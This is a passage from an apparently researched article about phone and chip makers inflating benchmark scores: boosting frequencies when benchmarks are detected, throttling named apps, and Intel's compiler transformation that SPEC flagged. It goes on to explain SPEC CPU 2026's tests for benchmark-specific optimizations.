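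A phone's chip contains a graphics processor and a central processor with several cores, each of which can run a program. The phone's software raises the processors' clock frequencies when an app has a lot to do and lowers them when it doesn't. A higher frequency usually needs a higher voltage, and power use is roughly proportional to frequency times the square of the voltage. If a graphics processor needs 5% more voltage to run at an 11% higher frequency, it uses about 22% more power (1.11 × 1.05² ≈ 1.22) to run at most 11% faster.

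Most of that power turns into heat. When the chip gets too hot, the software lowers the frequency, which is called thermal throttling. A manufacturer can raise a benchmark score by allowing a higher maximum frequency while the benchmark runs, by keeping the frequency high even when the processor has little to do, or by letting the phone get hotter before it slows down. Keeping the frequency high matters most for benchmarks made of many short tasks, which would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for the processor to speed up.

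### The Galaxy S4 and its list of benchmarks

The first phone to attract attention was the international version of Samsung's Galaxy S4, which used Samsung's Exynos 5 Octa chip. Andrei Frumusanu alleged on the Beyond3D forum that its graphics processor reached full speed only in certain benchmarks. Klug and Shimpi (2013) checked this for the review site AnandTech in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, reading the frequency from the phone while different apps ran. The graphics processor ran at 480 MHz in every game they tried, however demanding. In the benchmarks AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1, it ran at 532 MHz, 11% faster.

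GFXBench 2.7.0, a newer version of GLBenchmark, served as a good control because the developer, Kishonti, confirmed that the low-level tests in the two versions were identical. The phone ran the newer version at only 480 MHz. In a test of how many triangles the phone can draw per second, it averaged 43.2 million in the old version and 37.9 million in the new one, so the boost inflated the score by about 14%, slightly more than the frequency alone would explain.

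The phone also ran its central processor differently depending on the benchmark. The chip had four fast cores and four slower ones that used less power. When GLBenchmark 2.5.1 was open, the phone switched to the fast cores and kept them at 1.2 GHz or higher, even while the benchmark was idle at its menu. With GFXBench 2.7.0, it used the slower cores at 250 to 500 MHz. Galaxy S4s with a Qualcomm chip set every core to its maximum speed as soon as one of the chosen benchmarks opened.

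This second kind of boost was milder because any app with enough work could reach the same central processor frequencies, though it might take a moment. Games could not run the graphics processor at 532 MHz, so that part of the score reflected a speed that players never got.

Klug and Shimpi then looked inside the Samsung program that controlled the frequencies. They found the text "BenchmarkBooster" and a list of app names, including AnTuTu, Quadrant, Benchmark Pi and the free version of Linpack, but not the paid one. GLBenchmark 2.5.1 got the boost but wasn't on the list, so the phone must have identified it some other way. A setting called boost_mode changed from 0 to 1 whenever an affected benchmark opened.

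### Samsung's explanation

Samsung replied the next day that the phone's normal maximum was 533 MHz, and that this was lowered to 480 MHz for certain games that might overload the phone during long sessions. It said 533 MHz was available to apps usually used in full-screen mode, such as its browser, photo gallery, camera and video player, and "certain benchmarking apps". It denied intending to improve benchmark results.

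Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, tested these apps one by one. The browser, gallery and video player never went above 266 MHz, even when Shimpi loaded a demanding 3D page in the browser. The camera reached 532 MHz when he switched quickly between its live filters, but never for more than about a second. None of the four apps turned on boost_mode, which seemed to raise the phone's heat limit and let benchmarks stay at 532 MHz until they finished.

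Samsung was right that some of its own apps could briefly use the higher frequency, and Shimpi and Klug agreed that it made sense to deny it to games because of the heat. But heat is also a reason to restrict benchmarks. Graphics card makers had lowered their cards' frequency when they detected FurMark, a stress test designed to draw as much power as possible. Full-screen use doesn't explain the difference either, since both versions of Kishonti's benchmark filled the screen and only one got the boost. Samsung also didn't explain the name "BenchmarkBooster", as Engadget's *Samsung caught boosting benchmark performance numbers on Exynos devices* pointed out after the company's first reply.

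### Small gains across the industry

*They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, October 2013) reported results for 13 phones and tablets. Eight, made by Asus, HTC, LG and Samsung, raised the central processor to its maximum frequency when they detected at least one of seven benchmarks. The five that didn't were two Motorola phones, two of Google's Nexus devices and Nvidia's Shield. Apart from Apple and Motorola, every manufacturer the reviewers had worked with had shipped at least one device that did this.

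The gains were small. On Samsung's new Galaxy Note 3, reviewers compared the graphics test Basemark X with a renamed copy and found that the original's score was inflated by 3.3% when the phone drew to its screen and by 10% when it drew to memory. They couldn't explain the larger figure. For another benchmark, AndEBench, they compared the old version with a newer one that contained the same test under a different app name. The old version scored 4.4% higher, partly because the two had been compiled differently.

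A boost of a few percent could still matter, because many competing phones used the same Qualcomm chips and scored almost the same. But Asus, HTC, LG and Samsung all targeted a browser test called Vellamo, and this cancelled out much of the advantage each could gain over the others.

Bad publicity had little effect at first. The Note 3 came out after the articles about the Galaxy S4, yet it detected six of the seven benchmarks, including three that the Qualcomm version of the Galaxy S4 did not. AnandTech responded by giving its own copies of benchmarks private names. Futuremark, whose 3DMark rules already prohibited this kind of detection, removed several manufacturers' phones from its rankings.

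The practice then became much less common. *Benchmark Cheating Strikes Back* (Serrafero and Zimmerman, 2017), a report for the website XDA Developers, attributed the decline to both the criticism and changes to the benchmarks. Some benchmark developers had made their tests longer, so that a phone running at full speed would overheat and slow down before the end. Others, including the makers of Geekbench, had added ways to detect cheating.

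### OnePlus and the mini golf game

Serrafero and Zimmerman reported that benchmark cheating had returned. While testing an update for the OnePlus 3T, they found that the phone's software checked for Geekbench, AnTuTu and four other benchmarks by name. Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, built them a copy called "Bob's Mini Golf Putt" that ran the same tests.

The phone's slower cores spent 86.8% of the time at their maximum frequency when Geekbench ran under its own name, compared with 29.7% when it ran under the golf game's name. The scores rose much less, by about 3.5% for a single core (from 1,972 to 2,041) and 4% for all cores together (from 4,723 to 4,910). The faster cores do most of the computation in Geekbench, and they were rarely at their maximum frequency in either test.

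A second phone, the Meizu Pro 6, produced much larger differences. It switched off some of its cores unless a benchmark was running. Its single-core score was 1,594 when Geekbench ran under its real name and 822 when the app was disguised, a difference of 94%. The multi-core score was inflated by 61%. When critics first noticed this, Meizu argued that turning off cores saved power and reduced heat. That is a sensible reason to turn cores off in general, but it doesn't justify making an exception for Geekbench.

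OnePlus promised to stop targeting benchmarks, though it would keep the mechanism for games. Within months, XDA Developers found that the OnePlus 5 detected the same benchmarks and held all its slower cores at their maximum of 1.9 GHz. The cores ran at that speed 95% of the time in the public version of Geekbench and 24.4% of the time in a disguised version. Multi-core scores rose by about 5% on average and 6.5% at most, enough to put the phone ahead of others with the same chip. OnePlus had sent reviewers phones with this software, so almost every published benchmark result for the OnePlus 5 was probably too high.

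This time OnePlus said it was not running the chip beyond its rated speed, only showing the phone's "performance potential". The claim about rated speed was true. Ordinary apps could also reach 1.9 GHz, but they did not stay there because of the heat. During a long run of GFXBench, which the phone also detected, its outer surface reached more than 50°C, too hot to hold comfortably. Owners who wanted to know how well games would run needed results measured at a bearable temperature.

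OnePlus told the website that it would keep the boost. According to XDA Developers' *Huawei P20, Huawei Nova 3, and Honor Play delisted from 3DMark*, the company dropped the practice with its next phone, the OnePlus 5T.

### Huawei's exempted benchmarks

Huawei's 2018 phones had the largest gap in a graphics test. In *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) compared public and custom versions of benchmarks on several models. On the Honor Play, made by Huawei's sub-brand Honor, one GFXBench test ran 91% faster when the phone recognised the benchmark, at 127.36 frames per second instead of 66.54. The whole phone used 8.57 watts when it recognised the benchmark and 4.39 when it didn't.

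Huawei had introduced a limit that soon cut power to between 4 and 4.5 watts in demanding 3D apps, and then exempted a list of benchmarks from it. Games that weren't on the list still ran under the limit. Frumusanu did not object to the limit itself. The phone used almost the same energy per frame with or without benchmark detection, but with detection on it drew nearly twice as many frames per second and so produced heat nearly twice as fast.

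Wang Chenglu, Huawei's head of consumer software, did not deny any of this. He told the reviewers that other Chinese manufacturers published unrealistic scores and that Huawei could not "stay silent", much as Intel had justified its eqntott optimizations by pointing to its competitors. Wang also argued that benchmarks were becoming less representative of real use and that the industry needed a better standard. He may have been right, but exempting benchmarks from the power limit made their scores even less representative. Huawei promised to have third parties verify the benchmark figures in its future presentations.

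### A boost supplied with the chip

The phone maker seemed to be responsible in these cases, but Frumusanu (2020), in *Mobile Benchmark Cheating*, traced a boost to the chip supplier MediaTek. He became suspicious when an Oppo Reno3 Pro with one of MediaTek's older chips outscored an Oppo phone with a much more powerful new chip. UL, which had taken over Futuremark, gave him an anonymous copy of PCMark, a test of everyday tasks. Its scores differed from the public version's by 30% overall and by as much as 75% in important parts such as the writing test.

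Another version of the Reno3 Pro, with a Qualcomm chip, scored normally in PCMark, which suggested that Oppo had not added the boost. Frumusanu found a configuration file that applied a "Sports Mode" to a list of benchmarks. Among other changes, this mode kept the phone's memory at its maximum frequency and made the processor speed up sooner and stay fast longer. He found almost the same file in software for MediaTek phones from Vivo, Xiaomi, Realme, iVoomi and Sony, one of them with a chip from 2016. He did not have all these phones to test, and the benchmark entries in one were mostly disabled, so the file alone doesn't show how much each phone gained.

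The list on several phones also included a corporate version of GFXBench that few people outside the press used. A reviewer can therefore rely on a private copy only while vendors don't know its name.

After an update, the list disappeared from the Oppo phone but the boost remained. Frumusanu at first thought someone had hidden the list. Oppo later explained that it had removed the list, but the phone had stored the old settings and would use them until its owner reset it. Frumusanu concluded that Oppo had not fully understood the mechanism it had received from MediaTek.

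MediaTek replied that many companies ran devices at their highest performance during benchmarks "to show the full capabilities of the chipset", and that phone brands could change the settings. Frumusanu agreed that a test of a processor's limits might reasonably run at the highest frequency available to other apps. But PCMark is meant to measure how responsive a phone is in normal use, which depends heavily on how quickly its software raises the frequency, and Sports Mode changed that behavior during the test.

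### Slowing other apps instead

The OnePlus 9 Pro, released in 2021, ran benchmark apps at full speed and slowed popular apps down. Frumusanu (2021), in *Examining OnePlus' Performance Behaviour*, noticed the slowdown because the phone treated browser benchmarks as ordinary browsing. The phone scored 61.5 on Speedometer 2.0 in Chrome, and only 16.8 when he immediately ran it again. In a fresh installation of Vivaldi, a less popular browser, it scored 107, about the same as other phones with that chip.

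The phone was keeping Chrome off its fastest core, and in the second run Chrome used only the slowest ones. The phone similarly restricted dozens of other apps, including WhatsApp, YouTube, Microsoft Word and nearly all the apps OnePlus had installed. It restricted Uber but not its smaller competitor Lyft.

Renaming a benchmark to something meaningless, as testers had done since Quake III, would have revealed nothing. The OnePlus 9 Pro also gave full speed to apps it didn't recognise, so an unfamiliar name would have left the score unchanged and the measured inflation would have been zero. Frumusanu instead made his tests identify themselves as apps that the phone slowed down. John Poole of Primate Labs did the same with Geekbench, and used the method again in 2022 on Samsung's Galaxy S22:

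| Phone and test | Disguised as | Fall in score | How much higher the original score was |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 9 Pro, SPEC | Chrome | 20% | 25% |
| OnePlus 9 Pro, SPEC | Twitter | 36% | 56% |
| OnePlus 9 Pro, Geekbench 5 | Chrome or Twitter | 20% | 25% |
| OnePlus 9 Pro, PCMark writing test | LinkedIn | 34% | 52% |
| Galaxy S22, Geekbench, one core | Genshin Impact, a game | 46% | 85% |
| Galaxy S22, Geekbench, all cores | Genshin Impact | 35% | 54% |

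OnePlus said it had matched popular apps to "the most appropriate power" after customers complained about heat and battery life. Frumusanu thought battery life was the only sensible motive. Few owners seem to have noticed the slowdown, partly because the phone sped up briefly whenever they touched the screen. OnePlus implied that it had made the change after the launch, but early reviews had already recorded the same behaviour. The company didn't explain why it had kept the restrictions secret or applied them only to certain apps.

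Samsung's Game Optimizing Service (GOS) caused a bigger dispute in 2022. Users found its list of about 10,000 apps, which included Instagram, Netflix and TikTok but, according to 9to5Google, left out benchmarks such as 3DMark and Geekbench. Samsung said the service prevented phones from overheating during long games. BGR's *Samsung Sheds New Light On Galaxy S22 App Throttling Controversy* (2022) reported Samsung's claim that GOS slowed only games, but found the company's answers about the list and the benchmarks contradictory. Samsung explained that the service used the list to tell games from other apps, according to Android Authority's *Samsung might be throttling the performance of 10,000 apps* (2022).

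That explanation is plausible, so Instagram's presence on the list doesn't prove that Samsung slowed it. But Poole's test shows that the phone severely restricted at least one popular game, Genshin Impact. Because the game is demanding, a buyer might well have used Geekbench to judge how well a phone would run it, and would have expected much more speed than Samsung's software allowed.

### Delisting and performance modes

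Benchmark companies could remove phones from their rankings, though they could not force manufacturers to change them. UL (2018) tested three Huawei and Honor models with public and private copies of 3DMark and found that scores on the public copy were up to 47% higher. It delisted all three models and, based on AnandTech's results, the Huawei P20.

Geekbench delisted the OnePlus 9 and 9 Pro in July 2021. In a statement quoted by TechSpot (2021), it objected to "performance decisions based on application identifiers rather than application behavior", which it considered benchmark manipulation even though the phones had not boosted Geekbench. It removed Samsung's Galaxy S10, S20, S21 and S22 phones for the same reason in March 2022. Geekbench told Android Police that the Galaxy Note and cheaper A-series models would stay because its tests had found no problem with them.

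This distinction between identifiers and behaviour allows manufacturers to manage heat, as they must. A phone that slows down any app after ten minutes of heavy work will also slow down a long enough benchmark, but one that slows down Genshin Impact by name won't. The rule also covers phones that slow down other apps instead of speeding up benchmarks, such as the OnePlus 9 Pro, which a ban on boosting benchmarks would have missed.

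Delisting can be temporary. In a joint statement with Huawei, which Android Authority (2018) printed, UL said it would reinstate the scores once Huawei gave all its users access to a "Performance Mode". UL's rules permit such modes if they are off by default and the user chooses to turn them on. In 2013, Klug and Shimpi had similarly suggested that Samsung either let Galaxy S4 owners use the higher speed in any app or remove it.

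A performance mode answers the argument that buyers deserve to see what a chip can do, because anyone can switch it on and accept the heat. But some modes have little practical use. Oppo's comes with a warning that the phone will overheat, and Frumusanu thought it was useful only for getting high scores. Even so, he considered it a reasonable compromise, because the phone did not give benchmark apps special treatment by default. A manufacturer or reviewer could still publish a score from this mode without saying so, and readers might then compare it with another phone's normal score.

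### The American settlement over the Galaxy S4

Daniel Norcia sued Samsung in 2014 on behalf of Galaxy S4 buyers, alleging that the company had rigged the phone to detect benchmarks and misled customers about its speed. The courts dismissed most of the case, and by the end the only remaining claim was that Samsung had acted unfairly under California law by failing to disclose what the phone did.

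*Order re Final Approval, Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Incentive Award* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2021) approved a settlement in which Samsung paid $2.8 million into a fund. People who had bought a 16 GB Galaxy S4 in California between April and July 2013 could claim up to $10 each, an amount the parties justified by saying the processor had cost about $20. Only 7,468 of roughly 367,000 eligible buyers made a claim, so buyers received less than $75,000 altogether. The lawyers received $840,000 in fees, and whatever remained after other costs went to a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley.

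Many reports gave a much larger figure. Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019) put the settlement at $13.4 million, and Frumusanu later called it a judgment for that amount. The extra $10.6 million was the value the plaintiff's expert placed on Samsung's promise to change its conduct. The judge refused to count it because the expert had estimated what Samsung gained from the alleged scheme, not what buyers would gain from the promise. There was also no judgment that Samsung had cheated, and according to Top Class Actions, the company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

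Samsung promised only that, for three years, it would make its supplier confirm that new phones did not contain software that "detects and boosts the performance scores from benchmarking applications". The Galaxy S22 came out less than a year after the judge approved this wording. Because GOS slowed games but not benchmark apps, the promise probably didn't cover it.

### The Korean cases over the Galaxy S22

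Samsung soon released an update that let Galaxy S22 owners turn GOS off, and executive JH Han bowed in apology at the company's shareholders' meeting. In South Korea, 1,882 owners sued for 300,000 won each, according to ChannelNews' *Samsung Dodges Payout in Galaxy S22 Lawsuit*. A Seoul court agreed that Samsung's advertising was deceptive and likely to mislead consumers. Android Authority reported that the court awarded no damages because the owners had not proved any, and that it found GOS had limited only some demanding games, not the phone's general performance.

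The owners appealed. In March 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy S22 'GOS Controversy'* reported that the case had ended when the Seoul High Court imposed a mediated settlement. SamMobile (2026) reported that Samsung had to pay the owners compensation.

South Korea's Fair Trade Commission, which regulates advertising and had been examining the matter since 2022, could impose a far larger penalty. *Samsung could face at least $24 million fine for Galaxy S22 GOS* (Shaik, 2026) reported in September that the regulator viewed the phone's marketing as deceptive because GOS could cut peak graphics performance by more than half during sustained use. The regulator was considering a fine of 32.18 to 64.36 billion won and planned to decide at a meeting on 14 October. Even the lower figure is about 57 times the total the 1,882 owners had sought.

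## Intel's compiler and SPEC's written test for benchmark specials

In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to processor results it had already published, more than 2,600 of them according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The testers had all used Intel's oneAPI compiler. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to speed it up, through a transformation with "narrow applicability". The eqntott dispute of 1995 was about a very similar issue, but this time SPEC gave a public verdict. Its rules for SPEC CPU 2026 include a detailed test for such cases.

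The benchmark, xalancbmk, was one of ten programs in each of two integer suites in SPEC CPU 2017, the previous release. The SPECspeed suite, where it was called 623.xalancbmk_s, runs one copy of each program and measures how quickly it finishes. The SPECrate suite, where it was called 523.xalancbmk_r, runs many copies at once and measures how much work the system completes in a given time.

SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimization. It left the old ones in its database "for historical reference", although headlines called them invalidated. SPEC's page for one server made by xFusion still shows the score, with the warning further down under "Compiler Notes". A buyer who finds the score quoted in an advertisement probably won't see the warning.

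Server makers had submitted the affected results. They included HPE and, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), Dell. They may well have known nothing about the transformation. xFusion's page links to a description of compiler settings called "Intel-ic2023-official-linux64", which suggests the company simply used the settings Intel recommended.

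Versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of the compiler contained the transformation, according to findings by the hardware website Phoronix reported in TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. Tom's Hardware thought most of the tests dated from 2022, but xFusion was still using version 2023.0 in June 2023. Intel had removed the transformation by version 2023.2.3, which server makers generally used for its next generation of Xeon processors. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* noted that SPEC issued its warning only after this, and suspected that SPEC had discovered the problem some time earlier. If so, buyers kept comparing the scores for months after SPEC had reason to doubt them.

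Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision and was focused on "real world workload performance", but it did not defend or explain the transformation. A ServeTheHome reader offered a better defence, arguing that compiler engineers run the same test programs before every release, so a compiler becomes tuned to them without anyone setting out to cheat. That probably explains a good deal of benchmark tuning, but it fits less well with SPEC's finding that the compiler used knowledge of the benchmark's data, which a compiler doesn't normally see.

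### What knowledge of the data was worth

The program is based on Xalan-C++, open-source software that converts XML, a format for structured documents, into other formats such as web pages. How it spends its time depends heavily on which documents it converts. *The 523.xalancbmk_r Benchmark (June 2016 Development Kit)* (Colp, Amaral and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements of a development version. With the input that SPEC uses for scoring, the program spent 59% of its time in one function that destroys text strings it no longer needs, compared with 2% with SPEC's smaller training input. When the program alphabetised a list of 150,000 people, the function took almost no time.

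An engineer who knew the scoring input would have started with that function, though the source code alone gave little reason to work on it. SPEC did not say which part of the program Intel's compiler transformed, so it may not have been this function, but the example shows how much an engineer could learn from the data.

SPEC does allow what it calls feedback-directed optimization, in which the tester compiles the program, runs it on the training input, and compiles it again using data from that run. The current rules permit this only for peak scores and only with the training input. A run on that input would have shown that the string function hardly mattered.

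xFusion's result was a base score. All four C++ programs in the suite had the same optimization options, none of which named xalancbmk, but the transformation took effect anyway. As in the eqntott case, a base score offers no protection when the special treatment is inside the compiler.

A large gain on this input doesn't by itself prove special treatment. Colp and colleagues also compared two open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM, at their most aggressive setting. On the scoring input, LLVM's version of the program took a fraction of the time GCC's did.

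### How much the score rose

The best experiment would be to run the suite on one server with the transformation on and then off. SPEC's database allows a rougher comparison. The table uses three results. The xFusion result described above and one from SPEC (2023) carry the warning. The third, from SPEC (2024), dates from after the ruling and has no warning. Because these tests run many copies of each program at once, SPEC multiplies the usual ratio of times by the number of copies.

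| SPECrate integer result | Copies | Ratio for xalancbmk | Geometric mean of the other nine | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With warning, January 2023 | 24 | 142 | 86 | 1.65 |
| With warning, June 2023 | 104 | 604 | 366 | 1.65 |
| Without warning, April 2024 | 160 | 650 | 526 | 1.24 |

In both results with the warning, xalancbmk scored 1.65 times the average of the other programs, although one server ran more than four times as many copies as the other. In the later result, it scored 1.24 times the average. Dividing 1.65 by 1.24 gives 1.33, so the transformation seems to have made xalancbmk about 33% faster. Since it was one of ten programs, this raised the overall score by a factor of 1.33^(1/10), or 2.9%. Without that increase, xFusion's score of 385 would have been about 374.

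This estimate is uncertain because the last two servers had different processors of the same generation, with 52 cores in one and 80 in the other. The nine other programs scored between 23% and 59% higher on the larger server, while xalancbmk scored only 8% higher. If xalancbmk would normally have gained 23%, the transformation made it 15% faster and raised the overall score by 1.4%. If it would normally have gained 59%, the transformation made it 48% faster and raised the overall score by 4.0%.

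Phoronix estimated the gain at about 4% for SPECrate, at the top of this range, and 9% for SPECspeed. Because the SPECspeed score is a geometric mean of ten programs, xalancbmk alone would have had to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰) to raise it by 9%.

ServeTheHome noticed the effect when it compared an HPE server that had the warning with a Dell server that had newer, slightly faster Intel processors and the newer compiler. The Dell was faster in nine of the ten programs but clearly slower in xalancbmk.

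These gains are small compared with the one on matrix300, which raised IBM's overall score by about 25%, but they are still too large for SPEC to ignore. Under its 2026 rules, a vendor that tests a server before release must publish a new result if it learns that the finished product will be more than 1.75% slower overall.

Intel servers tested with the same compiler got roughly the same boost, so comparisons between them remained fairly accurate, but comparisons with AMD did not. ServeTheHome found no AMD results with the warning and attributed this to testers rarely using Intel's compiler for AMD processors.

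### What counts as a benchmark special

In the 2024 warning, SPEC cited rule 1.4 of SPEC CPU 2017, which was meant to encourage widely useful optimizations. For SPEC CPU 2026, rule 1.4.2 defines a benchmark special and sets out four tests, A to D. The definition covers optimizations tuned too narrowly to a SPEC benchmark to apply to independent real programs. It also covers "magic numbers", the constants that engineers build into an optimization. For example, a compiler might rearrange a loop only if it repeats more than 40 times. If 40 suits only one SPEC program, the number can make an otherwise reasonable optimization a special.

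SPEC also judges each performance method separately, defining it as a single optimization with only the parts it needs to work on its own, including its checks that a change is safe and worth making. A vendor therefore can't get a narrow trick approved by attaching it to a broad optimization.

A real program here means widely used, production-quality software that does meaningful work for a business, government, university or other user. The vendor may use all or any part of the program as its example.

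**Test A** identifies a special. It applies if someone demonstrates any one of three things:

1. The method uses signature detection, triggered by something specific to SPEC such as a name, a file path or a symbol in the program.
2. The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, input files or output files, or a stored copy of the compiler's own internal version of the program.
3. The method depends on information that someone could only have obtained from a SPEC benchmark before compiling it.

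The second condition also covers the compiler's internal version of the real program. Most SPEC programs began as open-source applications, so a vendor could otherwise copy the same code from the original project and say that none of it came from SPEC.

SPEC exempts several ordinary practices from the third condition. Testers may try many combinations of compiler options and keep the fastest. An optimization may check which instructions the processor supports, or use mathematical identities such as x × 1 = x. SPEC still allows feedback-directed optimization in peak scores.

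**Test B** clears a method if the vendor shows that it takes effect on at least one independently written piece of a real program and makes that piece more than 1.75% faster. The tester runs the code ten times with the method on and ten times with it off, then compares the median times. If the median is 100 seconds with the method off and 98 seconds with it on, the speedup is 100/98 − 1, or 2.04%, and the method passes. At 98.5 seconds the speedup is 1.52%, which is not enough.

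Failing Test B does not make a method a special. The two tests combine like this:

| Test A demonstrated | Test B demonstrated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Benchmark special |
| No | Yes | Not a benchmark special |
| Yes | Yes | SPEC considers C and D |
| No | No | SPEC considers C and D |

Tests C and D list indicators that require judgement. Under C, a method looks like a special if real programs would hardly ever meet its preconditions because they are so specific, or if it would not work or would bring no reasonable benefit in real programs. Under D, a method looks legitimate if it helps a common class of programs or several very different pieces of code, including other SPEC benchmarks. A magic number counts in the vendor's favour if a similar value is close to the best choice for at least one real program.

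D also accepts a speedup of more than 1.75% in software written specially to test the method. SPEC treats this as weaker evidence than a gain in an ordinary program, and treats a gain in a real program as the strongest evidence. The real programs used as evidence under C and D must not have been designed or altered to resemble a SPEC benchmark. SPEC must also be able to inspect the source code and inputs of everything the vendor uses in the tests.

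The TPC's clause on benchmark specials lists eight questions, and the council weighs the answers. Under SPEC's test, evidence alone can settle the easy cases, and only the contested ones require judgement.

### Names in compiler settings

Separate rules bar testers from using compiler settings that name a benchmark's source files, variables or functions. A compiler might, for example, have a setting that copies a named function into every place that calls it, which saves the time spent on the calls. A tester could then speed up a SPEC program by naming its busiest function. A customer could not reuse the setting, because her program would have no function with that name.

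Moving the name somewhere else doesn't help, because SPEC defines a compiler setting as any means of choosing how to translate its source code, including environment variables and choices made when installing the compiler.

SPEC also forbids settings that replace a benchmark function with a ready-made version based on the function's name. It makes a few exceptions for functions that many programs share. For example, testers may swap in standard library routines for matrix arithmetic in peak scores for the floating-point suites.

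SPEC allows systems that optimize a program while it runs to adapt to what they observe, but forbids them to identify the same program on its next run by its file name, size, checksum or symbols. In an extreme case SPEC describes, a system detects which program is starting and what its inputs are, then just prints the answer.

### Applying the tests to three compiler optimizations

SPEC wrote these tests long after it dropped matrix300 and eqntott, and it judged xalancbmk under the 2017 rules. The verdicts in this table are therefore the author's reading, not SPEC's.

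| Optimization | Test A | Test B | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking in matrix300 | Not shown | Shown | Allowed |
| Exact pattern matching in eqntott | Probably shown | Probably not shown | Special |
| The xalancbmk transformation | Shown, on SPEC's findings | Unknown | Probably a special |

Blocking easily passes SPEC's written test. A compiler can block a matrix multiplication without using any information about SPEC, and the best block size depends mainly on the processor's cache. To satisfy Test B, a vendor would need only one independent engineering program that multiplies large matrices. The speedup on nasa7 would not count toward Test B, because nasa7 was also a SPEC benchmark, but it would count toward Test D.

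The rule would therefore have done nothing about the misleading matrix300 scores, which SPEC could fix only by removing the program.

The eqntott compilers are harder to classify under Test A. They recognised a pattern in the code, while SPEC's examples of signature detection are names, paths, environments and symbols. But a pattern precise enough to match only eqntott's comparison function is specific to SPEC, and probably depends on information from the benchmark. If the compiler stored a copy of that function for comparison, it would also meet the second condition.

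Such a compiler would have trouble with Test B, since an exact pattern would rarely match anyone else's code. The general optimization that Andy Glew defended would pass, because it would speed up other programs that process lists of small numbers. Intel's faulty version would have broken SPEC's rules even if it had passed these tests, since SPEC separately requires an optimization to generate correct code for programs other than its benchmarks.

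SPEC's finding about prior knowledge of xalancbmk's code and data closely matches the third condition of Test A. Anyone can read Xalan's source code without buying a SPEC benchmark, but that would not explain the knowledge of SPEC's data.

Intel might have had a chance on test B. SPEC called the transformation narrow, but it could still have been useful elsewhere. If Intel had found one independent piece of code that ran 2% faster with it, tests A and B would have been satisfied and the committee would have had to consider C and D. It would probably still have ruled against Intel, but the ruling would have been a matter of judgement.

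### How little 1.75% proves

Test B doesn't compare the gain in the real program with the gain in the benchmark. An optimization could triple the speed of a SPEC program, speed up one other piece of code by 2%, and pass, even though SPEC's stated aim is to exclude methods that mainly improve benchmark scores.

The 2% speedup may not be noticeable in the whole program, because SPEC allows the vendor to test a portion of a program by itself, using data captured from a full run. If that portion accounts for 1% of the running time, making it 2% faster speeds up the whole program by about 0.02%.

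A vendor can also search through many programs and report only the one that passes, which may have passed by luck. Suppose running times vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2%, and the method takes effect in many programs without making any of them faster. The difference between two medians of ten runs then has a standard deviation of about 1%, and about one program in 20 will appear to gain more than 1.75%. If running times vary by only 1%, about one in 2,300 will. SPEC could expose a lucky result by repeating the measurement.

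The vendor also chooses the processor, the compiler options and the input. *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes* (2024) makes a related criticism of SPEC CPU 2017, arguing that performance reported for one configuration hides many cases in which processors compare quite differently. A method that gains 2% in the vendor's setup might gain nothing in a customer's, or even slow the program down.

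A higher threshold would also create problems, because compilers contain many optimizations, and many useful ones probably speed up a typical program by less than 1.75%. SPEC partly allows for this by treating a failure on Test B as inconclusive. Requiring gains in several unrelated programs would be a better safeguard than raising the percentage, and SPEC already counts such gains as evidence under Test D. But a vendor that passes B never reaches D if nobody has demonstrated A.

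Outsiders can't easily demonstrate A. To show that a compiler contains pieces of a benchmark, they have to examine the compiler, and Intel does not publish all of its compiler's source code. SPEC's source code requirement covers the programs in the tests and does not mention the compiler. Outsiders can't easily run Test B either, unless the vendor provides a way to turn off just the optimization in question.

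SPEC's committee has the expertise to investigate, but the chip makers and server vendors on it have a stake in the outcome. If the committee rejects an Intel optimization, Intel's competitors gain, while scores fall for servers sold by Dell and HPE, which are also members according to a later report by Tom's Hardware. The 2024 ruling shows that such a committee can still act against a powerful member.

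Open-source compilers are easier to check because anyone can read their code. Results for SPEC CPU 2026 now state whether the compiler is a "Vendor" or a "Community" product, and SPEC (2026) lists Intel's newest compiler as "Vendor". Under D, it counts in a method's favour if the maintainers of a community compiler have accepted it. That is reasonable evidence because they have to maintain the code they accept, though some of them work for companies that sell processors.

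An early result from SPEC CPU 2026 shows why SPEC can't judge an optimization by its effect on the score. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM on the suite. The newer version ran sealcrypto, which searches encrypted data without decrypting it, 63% faster on an Intel system, 90% on an AMD system and 129% on an Nvidia system. The Intel gain on sealcrypto alone would raise the overall score of the 14-program suite by 3.6%, and the Intel system's score rose by only about 4% in total.

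Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a single program, whose gain was probably larger than the one SPEC objected to in xalancbmk. ServeTheHome could not tell which of LLVM's many changes was responsible. There is no sign of cheating in its figures, and processors from three makers benefited. Someone would have to find the change in LLVM's public code and try it on other encryption programs to learn whether the higher score is justified.

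## Intel's Binary Optimization Tool and Geekbench

In March 2026, two years after SPEC ruled against Intel's compiler, the company released the Binary Optimization Tool (BOT), which speeds up other companies' finished programs by rewriting their instructions as they start. BOT only works on a short list of programs. Intel's first list contained 12 games and one other program, the processor benchmark Geekbench 6. Intel disclosed this, and Geekbench still did all its work when BOT sped it up, but Geekbench's developer, Primate Labs, decided that the resulting scores should not count.

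### Rewriting a finished program

Unlike SPEC's programs, which the tester compiles, Geekbench and most games reach the user already compiled into machine instructions. Their developers choose the compiler and usually want one version that runs on many processors, including old ones and AMD's. BOT lets Intel improve the instructions afterwards.

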